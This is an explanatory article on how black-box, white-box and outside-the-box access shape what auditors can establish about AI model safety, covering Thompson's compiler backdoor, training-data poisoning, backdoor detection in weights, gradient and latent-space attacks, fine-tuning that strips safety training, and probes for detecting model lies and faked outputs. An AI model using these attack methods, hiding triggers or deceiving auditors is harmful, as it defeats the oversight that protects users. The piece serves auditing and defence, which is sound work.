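# What access to an AI model lets an auditor establish about its safety and security

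## Inspecting a model and showing that it is safe

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, someone other than the developer checks whether claims about the model or the developer are true. Most of these claims concern safety and security, such as that the model will not help a novice make a weapon, or that nobody outside the company can copy it. For some models, auditors get only a chat window and a document from the developer. For others, they also get access to the model's internal numbers, the data it was trained on, or the company's records and staff. What an auditor can conclude depends on this access. It also depends on what the auditor is trying to show, since a single observation can establish that a fault exists, but even a great many may not rule out faults.

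### Models, weights and training data

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question typed in English, and computes an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that models acquire their abilities from examples instead of instructions written by programmers. The input passes through layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight.

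Training determines a model's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. When the model's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts many of them to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For leading models, these examples, called the training data, come from across the internet. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with smaller, chosen sets of examples and with feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others. The result is a file of weights, often billions of them, and comparatively short code for running the model.

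Most people use AI models through a larger system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. These systems commonly include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. An auditor has to distinguish the model from the system, because a system may refuse to explain how to make nerve gas only because a filter blocks an answer the model would give.

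### What developers release

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else accesses the model through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or training code. In data up to April 2025, over half of commercially available models were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors it.

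"Open-source model" should mean more than a model with downloadable weights, though people often use the phrase that way. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

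The definition of open source AI is disputed, and the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* acknowledges a heated debate over what a developer must hand over. In *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, the software founder Peter Zaitsev told ITPro that a single pass-or-fail standard is a mistake and that openness is better described as a spectrum. For an auditor, the important detail is that a developer who cannot lawfully share some of the training data may describe it instead, so even a model that fully meets the definition may have been trained on data that no outsider has seen. An auditor who rebuilt a substantially equivalent model and found it harmless would have only weak evidence that the original has no rare flaw, because the two models are not the same.

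### Correct, safe and secure

These words name different properties, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming letters, and a written specification lists which letters go to which department.

The model is *correct* if it does what its specification says, which here means sending every letter to the department listed. It is *safe* if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A correct model can still be unsafe. If the specification assigns letters about chest pain to a clinic that opens its post once a week, a correct model will delay an urgent case. The model is *secure* if it withstands an adversary who wants to steal, alter or misuse it. A model that sorts every ordinary letter correctly may still follow an instruction that a sender has hidden in a letter, such as to forward the day's patient records to an outside address.

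Current models are not yet secure in this sense. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

Writers define safety and security slightly differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside examination of the leading AI companies, treats harm that a user causes on purpose as a safety issue and reserves "security" for protecting the system, its weights and its users' data against theft, manipulation and disruption. Someone who talks a model out of its safeguards raises both issues, so a claim that a model is "secure" needs to name the adversary and what the adversary wants. With open weights, theft of the weights is no longer a concern because anyone can download them, but protecting against alteration becomes harder.

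### One failure and every input

An auditor can show that a model has a certain failure by finding one input that produces it, but to show that the model lacks the failure, the auditor must establish that no possible input produces it. Tests in which the failure doesn't occur can prove this only if they cover every input the model could receive.

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a machine his university had bought. Testing all 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would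 ask for.

The remark is a little too strong. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the software writer Hillel Wayne points out that if a function has a small, finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct, and that even when this isn't possible, a test proves the absence of bugs for the inputs tested.

Neither exception helps much in auditing a language model. Such models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the multiplier's 2⁵⁴, and real inputs are far longer. Even if a model passes a test, it may later fail on the same input, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, these systems can produce inconsistent outputs when the input is identical.

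In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to rely on rules of thumb to choose which ones are relevant. They argue that this is why testing from outside has been unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss. Their examples include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

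Testing is still useful. If a model handles thousands of ordinary requests properly, that is good evidence that it seldom fails on such requests, which is what a buyer wants to know for many purposes. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will fare against an adversary, who keeps trying inputs until one works rather than picking them at random from ordinary use.

### Why reading weights is unlike reading source code

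Dijkstra thought that people could show a program is correct by reasoning from its structure instead of treating it as a closed box. A program's structure is in its source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read.

Reasoning about each part of a program in turn can take far fewer steps than checking every route through it. *Structured programming*, a working paper by Dijkstra from August 1969, considers a program made of N successive choices, each of the form "if this condition holds, do A, otherwise do B". There are 2ᴺ routes through such a program, and checking each one separately takes N × 2ᴺ steps of reasoning. A reader can instead work out what each choice achieves whichever branch the computer takes (two steps per choice) and then combine the results (N more steps), for a total of 3N. For 20 choices, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million. The conclusion covers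 every input because the reasoning uses the program's text and not a sample of runs.

Inspection saves work only if a person can state what effect each part has. No part of a weight file meets that condition. The file is a long series of numbers, and no line contains a rule such as "refuse requests for malware". An auditor with the weights can reproduce every multiplication that leads to an answer and still not know which other inputs would lead to a harmful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, and this applies even to experts who have the weights.

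A compiled program is translated from human-readable source code into a form that a machine can run. A model's weights have no such human-readable original, although they too are hard to read and produced by an automatic process. The training data is not the original either. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* states that training data does not equate to software source code, although it is important for studying a model.

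Auditors also lack a complete specification of what the model should do. The multiplier had an exact one, since the right answer to every multiplication is its product. Nobody has a comparable document that defines the right output for every possible request to a general-purpose model, and phrases like "helpful and harmless" are far too vague to serve as one. Even an auditor who understood the weights completely would therefore have no complete standard to check them against. It is still possible to state narrower properties exactly, and mathematicians can formally prove some of them.

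An auditor can learn some things about a model's behaviour directly from its weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compared models before and after further training and found that the largest directions of change in the weights corresponded to newly acquired behaviours, including planted backdoors. The method needs no training data, but it relies on having the earlier version for comparison. When it was applied to the weights of a single model alone, detection was perfect for some models and near random for others. The method therefore provides useful evidence, but it falls far short of letting an auditor determine from the weights what rule a model follows.

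### What readable code can hide

Weights are hard to read, but even readable code can mislead an auditor. The standard example is Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which described an attack through the compiler, the program that translates source code into the form a computer runs.

Thompson began by altering a C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login command. Whenever it compiled that command, it produced a login program that accepted both the user's real password and one that Thompson had chosen. This change alone would not have stayed secret for long, because anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed it.

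The C compiler, however, is itself written in C, and an existing copy compiles each new version. So Thompson added another alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He needed to compile this doctored source only once. After installing the result as the official compiler, he could delete the alterations from the source. From then on, the official compiler turned its own clean source code into another doctored compiler, and the login command's clean source code into a login program with a backdoor. Nobody could find the extra password by reading the source code of either program, because neither contained it.

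Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted code. He added that the same trick would be even harder to detect in the hardware's built-in instructions. A margin note in an annotated copy of his lecture cites a later doctoral dissertation with a countermeasure, so the attack can be detected in principle, though an auditor still has to think of examining the compiler.

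Weights, too, come out of a build process, which takes in training code and training data. An auditor who reads the published training code and finds nothing wrong still needs separate evidence that this code, run only on the data described, produced the weights in the file. The data deserves particular suspicion. According to the key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, as few as 250 malicious training documents can matter, and because developers collect so much text from the internet, someone who doesn't work for the developer could plant them. With most open-weight models, the auditor cannot look for such documents at all. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that lacking the training data also makes it harder to search the model itself for a backdoor, because many interpretability tools need sample inputs that resemble the training data, and the auditor's samples contain nothing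 like the backdoor's trigger.

### Three kinds of access

Casper and colleagues supply the vocabulary that most writers on the subject now use for what an auditor can see:

- **Black-box access** means sending inputs to a model and seeing its outputs, with nothing of its inner workings.
- **White-box access** means access to the weights and internal computations, including the ability to retrain the model.
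- **Outside-the-box access** means access to information around the model, such as its training data, code, documentation, internal test results and the details of its deployment.

There are intermediate grades, in which a developer shows an auditor some internal values but not the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, which a description of the system does not. Casper and colleagues think this minimum is far from sufficient. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

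White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, as Dijkstra recommended for programs, but auditors cannot yet reason from those internals to show that the model is safe, as he did from a program's structure to show that it was correct. The access mostly helps them search for failures more effectively. Outside-the-box access lets them examine the training process that produced the model, which is the equivalent of Thompson's compiler.

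Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that white-box access typically leaves it out. Anyone relying on a "white-box audit" should find out whether the auditor saw the training data.

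## Stating the claim and choosing the access it needs

The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are examining. "The model is safe" is too vague to determine this, because it leaves out who will use the model, for what purpose, and which harms count. An auditor who accepts that claim as stated could run almost any test, get a good score and report that the model is safe.

### From "safe" to a claim that could turn out false

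Engineers in industries such as car-making and healthcare deal with the same difficulty by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines this as showing that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a chatbot in a library would therefore not carry over to the same model running commands in a power station.

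*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common layout for a safety case that separates claims, arguments and evidence. A test score is evidence, but someone still has to argue from the score to the claim, and that step is easy to leave out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about data from systems already in use, where an evaluator has to establish which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions. More data won't help unless it was collected with that claim in mind.

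Suppose a developer says that its chatbot is safe with respect to chemical weapons. An auditor might restate this as "Five specialists who spend two weeks trying cannot get the version of the public chat service released on 1 March to give nerve agent instructions that an independent chemist judges workable." The new claim can be tested because it specifies a system, a version, a behaviour, an amount of effort and a judge, but this also makes it narrower than the original.

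*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) advises auditors to decide before testing, where feasible, what will count as enough evidence. No single accuracy figure suits every claim, because the required evidence depends on how severe and reversible the errors would be, who would suffer them and what the alternatives are. According to the paper, the provider should supply evidence of the system's capabilities and known limits, and the organisation that deploys the system must show that this evidence applies to its own use.

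### Six kinds of claim

One success proves that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot is harder, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Showing this depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the most the model can do. Evaluators often want a "helpful-only" version of the model for this, one the developer has not trained to refuse. If users will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), evaluators need to try fine-tuning it too.

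Claims about what a model *tends* to do are claims about how often it does it. A model that can write malware may almost never do so when a programmer asks for help with a web form, and many buyers care more about the rate than the ability. Claims about safeguards concern how long someone of a given skill must work to get past the refusals and filters.

A hidden behaviour is a tendency in a model that ordinary use and direct questions do not reveal, so a low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use is very little evidence against one. Whether an outsider could steal or alter the weights depends on servers, passwords and people, so an auditor cannot establish it by talking to the model. An auditor also cannot learn from the model whether the company follows its stated procedures, such as holding back a release until certain tests are complete.

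The table gives the least access with which an auditor could reasonably test each kind of claim. More access would often strengthen the result.

| What the claim is about | Least access | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Black-box; for a claim that it cannot do something, a helpful-only version with filters off, and fine-tuning if users will have it | Skilled people tried for a stated time to bring out the ability and failed |
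| What the model tends to do | Black-box, in conditions like those of real use | The behaviour is rarer than a stated rate on inputs like the ones in the test |
| How well its safeguards hold | Black-box, with permission to attack and, ideally, a way to test each filter separately | Attackers of a stated skill did not get through with a stated amount of effort |
| Whether it hides a behaviour | White-box, and the training data if the developer will show it | Methods that have found planted behaviours in other models found none in this one |
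| Whether anyone can tamper with it or steal it | Outside-the-box: servers, security records and staff. For weights that the user has downloaded, the file and the user's own machines | The auditor found no open route among those examined, on the dates of the examination |
| Whether the company follows its stated procedures | Outside-the-box: logs, records of decisions and staff | The company did what it said in the cases that the auditor examined |

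### A public agency chooses a coding assistant

Suppose a public agency wants a coding assistant for the programmers who maintain its benefits website. The assistant would read the agency's code, write changes to it and run some commands itself. The agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, or it can rent a closed model from the company that makes it. Before choosing, its security team writes down four claims that it needs to settle:

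1. In the agency's ordinary work, fewer than 1 in 100 of the changes that the assistant writes contain a serious security flaw.
2. Skilled attackers who spend two weeks hiding instructions in files and web pages that the assistant reads cannot get it to send out the agency's code or passwords.
3. Nobody has planted a trigger in the model that makes it write weakened code.
4. The model that answers the programmers is the one that auditors examined, and nobody without authorisation can alter it or read what the programmers send to it.

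Claim 1 is about a tendency, claim 2 about safeguards and claim 3 about a hidden behaviour. Claim 4 is about tampering, and if the agency rents, it also covers whether the company follows its procedures. The team left out whether the assistant writes useful code because it will learn that from a short trial.

If the agency downloads the open-weight model, it has white-box access without asking anyone and controls the machines that claim 4 is about, but it probably can't see the training data. If it rents the closed model, it gets black-box access and whatever documents the company publishes. For anything more, it must rely on the company's cooperation or on an auditor to whom the company has given access.

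### What deeper access lets an auditor do

The table uses the access categories of Casper and colleagues, who call the levels between black-box and white-box "grey-box". An auditor with grey-box access might see, for example, the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents. They argued that this was too little even for a system whose users would only ever have black-box access.

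One argument for giving auditors a model's weights is that it helps them find attacks. With the weights, an auditor can compute *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in each internal number, or in the input, would raise or lower the chance of a particular output. The auditor can then follow the gradients towards a harmful answer instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can, but workable methods exist. They often produce apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Attackers can benefit from such white-box methods even when the target is closed. People built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

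An auditor with the weights can also change the model's internal activations directly, which is called a latent-space attack. Some failures, such as backdoors, may be easier to trigger this way than by searching for the right prompt. Good behavior under such an attack is stronger evidence about the model's worst case. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training almost entirely and restore abilities the developer had tried to remove.

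Access to the internals may also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without access to the internals, the auditor can only try conversations and look for pandering. With it, the auditor can also train a classifier to tell, from the model's internal values, whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If this proves impossible, the model seems to have nothing to base pandering on. But a weak classifier would fail even if the information were there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

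Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who learns that the training feedback came from an unrepresentative group knows which biases to test for, and one who sees the developer's own test results can avoid repeating its work. Researchers have found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets, which was possible only because the data was open.

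*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favorable to black-box testing. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer of the risks of deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. They show this only if the developer passes on the model's real answers. The paper does not settle in which contexts stronger access is necessary.

### Information and time

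A label such as "black-box" describes only an auditor's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information from the developer and the time allowed as separate matters. It proposes three levels of access for testing whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack. Each level includes what the previous one provides.

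| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and the option of turning filters off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds internal values, gradients, free choice of training objective and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and left out of the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
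| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to make concrete the "appropriate" access for outside evaluators that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but doesn't define. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways and that they had only public information about current practice. They think the leading companies could clearly provide Level 2 access. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

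Many evaluators have had less access than even Level 1 requires. Level 1 includes the Code's 20 days, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version evaluators tested may differ from the one it releases.

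Labels such as "grey-box" and "white-box" don't have fixed meanings. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, even though the two papers share an author. An audit report should therefore give the label and also say what the auditor could do and for how long.

Charnock and colleagues think a developer can, to some extent, make up for less of one resource with more of another. For example, a company that can't spare the time might show evaluators the word probabilities, which let them reach a statistically sound result from fewer samples. But they don't regard the resources as true substitutes. They argue that an evaluator with the full training dataset but only black-box access would still find a backdoor very hard to detect.

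### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the question of substitution by experiment. They replaced the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that they trained to do one auditing task. The probe received only the information that an auditor with certain resources would have, and they varied three of these resources:

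- *access*, starting with the model's output alone, then adding its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time, from the output end inwards (a hidden layer is a stage of the computation whose values users never see);
- *data*, the number of queries or transcripts available;
- *compute*, represented by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They trained and scored probes at each point on this grid. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score that any of their probe designs achieved with access ℓ, data n and compute p. Combinations with the same P form a curve, like a contour line on a map. Where a curve connects a point with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor can trade one for the other and get the same score. Where it runs parallel to the data axis, extra data doesn't improve the score. An untested probe design might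 score higher with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

**Fairness gaps.** In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for them:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

A model that approves 70% of one group and 60% of the other has a gap of 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's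 outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

**Faked responses.** In the second task, the auditor submits an input, and a hypothetical dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues made the fake plausible by choosing a substitute that reversed the model's yes-or-no answer but kept a similar level of confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers.

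The probe was scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. An AUROC of 1 means that every fake scores higher than every honest response, and random guessing would get 0.5.

With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had, because the answer alone doesn't reveal the input that produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. More data helped once the probe had some of this access, but the gains were small after about 100 queries per model, and no amount of data could replace access in this task. A developer willing to fake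 an answer might also fake the internal values. Goyal and colleagues note that this is harder, and that catching it would take a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

The third task, on lies, used four open-weight language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection in which each reply is labeled as honest or a lie. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not those instructions.

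| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer improved the probe's score slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did, and the best result needed both. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Results differed widely between models, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, it also kept improving with deeper layers, and more data could make up for missing layers.

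The probes scored much lower on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model answers a potentially harmful question differently than it would in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. When probes had access to hidden layers, extra data made them slightly worse on average at detecting new kinds of lie. Extra access also made them worse at detecting some new kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. In support of this, Llama's score dropped least on a kind of lie where the model may also have had such an instruction.

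Two of the three tasks used toy classifiers that take five numbers as input and are much simpler than a commercial language model. All the auditors were simulated, and they trained on examples labelled with the right answers, which a real auditor seldom has. The plots comparing resources show the best of 64 runs at each setting, which overstates how well a typical probe performs. "Access" here meant reading internal values. The probes could not fine-tune a model, attack it with gradients or inspect its training data, so the small benefit of deeper layers in detecting lies is no evidence against the methods that Casper and colleagues consider most valuable.

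The experiments support deciding what access an auditor needs separately for each claim. More queries can replace deeper access when the claim is about the average of a model's outputs, but no number of queries will help when the outputs show no sign of the fault.

### Asking for enough access and no more

One way to choose is to suppose that the claim is false and ask whether an auditor with a given kind of access would notice. If claim 1 on the agency's list were false, the assistant's output would contain flawed code. The agency can look for it with black-box access to either model, and should spend its money on a large set of tasks from its own work. Asking the company for weights would add little. Claim 2 also concerns something visible from outside, so the agency needs permission to attack the rented system and a generous limit on the number of attempts.

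If claim 3 were false, an auditor without access to the model's internals would notice nothing until someone entered the trigger. In an auditing contest that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team without them missed. The agency can at least begin such a search on the open-weight model. For the rented model, it would have to find out whether anyone independent has done the search, and with what access. For both models, the lie-detection results suggest that a detector that works on known examples may fail on one that somebody has planted. Claim 4 could be false without any change in the quality of the answers, so checking it means examining the agency's own servers or the company's. If the servers are the company's, the assurance available will depend partly on the contract.

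Charnock and colleagues list several serious reasons for companies to resist access beyond what a claim needs. Word probabilities can let an evaluator infer details of a model's design, and activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Notes on how to get past a filter would be valuable to an attacker. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another, and every audit takes up staff time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accordingly supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and fit for purpose. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has set out a matrix relating access to risk, in a project that Google supported.

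Companies also have less creditable reasons for restricting access. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper audits can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which can damage a developer's reputation and possibly make it legally liable. Campaigners want regulators to be able to require deeper access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, welcomed draft EU rules that would let evaluators access a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and anything open to the provider's own employees. It argues that evaluators can't find some serious risks just by querying a model.

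Much of the security problem comes from how auditors get access, and companies can reduce it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor's programs run on the company's servers and the auditor cannot copy the weights. This allows almost every white-box technique, though designing a flexible and secure interface remains an open problem. Auditors can also work at the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends matching the controls to the sensitivity of the material, with time limits and a cap on queries for the most sensitive. OpenAI capped queries when it let the evaluation group Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

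The argument for limiting auditors' access is therefore strongest where deeper access would barely improve the answer, as with fairness gaps. It is weak for a claim like the agency's third, that the model has no backdoor, because black-box tests provide little evidence about it. A company may still refuse deeper access in that case, but it can't then offer good black-box results as proof of the claim.

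If the agency can't settle a claim, it still has to decide what to do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each possibility the evidence leaves open. For example, the agency might keep the assistant away from login and payment code and have a programmer review everything else it writes. If those precautions would be adequate even if the model had a trigger, the agency can go ahead with claim 3 unresolved. Otherwise, it needs the deeper access or a different assistant.

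## Reading technical reports and system cards as evidence

An agency choosing between coding assistants will probably start with what the developers have published, because reading it takes little effort and no permission. A *technical report* describes how a developer built a model and how the model performs, while a *system card* describes the model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. The two overlap, and neither is an audit, because the company that wrote it also sells the model.

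Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its system cards analyse "some dimensions of risk". It also publishes a broader risk report, which it expects to renew every three to six months.

### What it would take to check each statement

Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 with the model on 22 September 2026. Any customer can test some of its statements, but only Anthropic can test others. The table sorts four examples by what someone would need to check them. *Misalignment*, in the last row, means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

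| What a check needs | Example from the card | Who could make the check |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | The model rarely refuses harmless requests | Any customer with a list of harmless requests |
| The weights, or a version without the usual safeguards | A helpful-only version was better than Claude Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign | Anthropic, and evaluators to whom it gives that version |
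| Training data or internal records | Internal measures show no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development because of AI | Anthropic, and auditors with outside-the-box access |
| No available evidence would settle it | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Nobody directly, though a reader can judge the argument |

If the model were open-weight, anyone with enough computing power could check the statements in the second row, but those in the third could not be checked unless the developer also released its data and records.

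A reader may be unable to tell a false statement about training from a true one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. A correction dated 24 November 2025 disclosed that the model had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles. The mistake did less damage than it might have, because the reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set that the model had not trained on. But no customer could have found the mistake by using the model.

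The wording of a claim also matters. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5, where a jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. This describes the result of a search, and the reader needs to know how thorough the search was, because ten people trying for a month and one person trying for an afternoon could both truthfully report finding no evidence.

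The card also contains unflattering results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks itself) without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it did worse than Claude Opus 5 on requests about tracking and surveillance. A company has little reason to invent such findings, so a reader can accept them more readily than the reassuring ones. But the unflattering results don't show that the company has disclosed everything, because it could admit several small faults and leave out a large one.

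### Three conclusions in the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 has "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. It bases this mostly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests and had several of the failings that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anyone assessing this reasoning therefore has to read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, where the company reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty. They should also check the definition of CB-2, which may be different in older cards, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

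Anthropic published one figure for Opus 5.5 only later, in the system card for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Teams of specialists wrote reports with the models' help, and graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the reports without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card by the blogger thezvi, quotes estimates of 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The reviewer agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered it.

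It is reasonable to withhold the detailed questions and answers behind a conclusion like this, since they might help someone build a weapon. But a customer can't make up for the missing evidence by testing the model, because Anthropic has put expanded biological safeguards on the public version, and dangerous questions will largely test those safeguards. The card's summary cites outside testing for its conclusion about AI research but not for this one. A reader may conclude that Anthropic's testers saw no large jump from the previous model, but has to trust their judgement about how close the model is to the threshold.

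Anthropic wants to know whether its models are speeding up the development of further models. It reports that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1, is far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and has not produced a sustained twofold acceleration on internal measures. This conclusion had a limited outside check, but the measures depend on what happens inside the company, and readers cannot see the underlying records.

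Before release, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, examined whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic, or would do so now that staff could use Opus 5.5. It had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. METR states that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's statement that external testing was consistent with its determination therefore does not mean that METR confirmed the twofold figure.

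Within weeks, there was reason to doubt the conclusion. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). In 32 of 100 repeated fits of METR's statistical model, the factor was 2 or more. Thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore could not confidently deny that it had reached the threshold when it released Mythos 5.2. It seems right that Anthropic could not be confident, although the estimate was for a later internal model and most of the fits fell below 2. Anthropic then announced, in an update to the filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, since its policy covers acceleration that the company will "observe or expect".

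All of this is consistent with the September statement, but it shows how little the statement covered. The finding that internal measures showed no sustained doubling was only about the past, and the policy also concerned the future.

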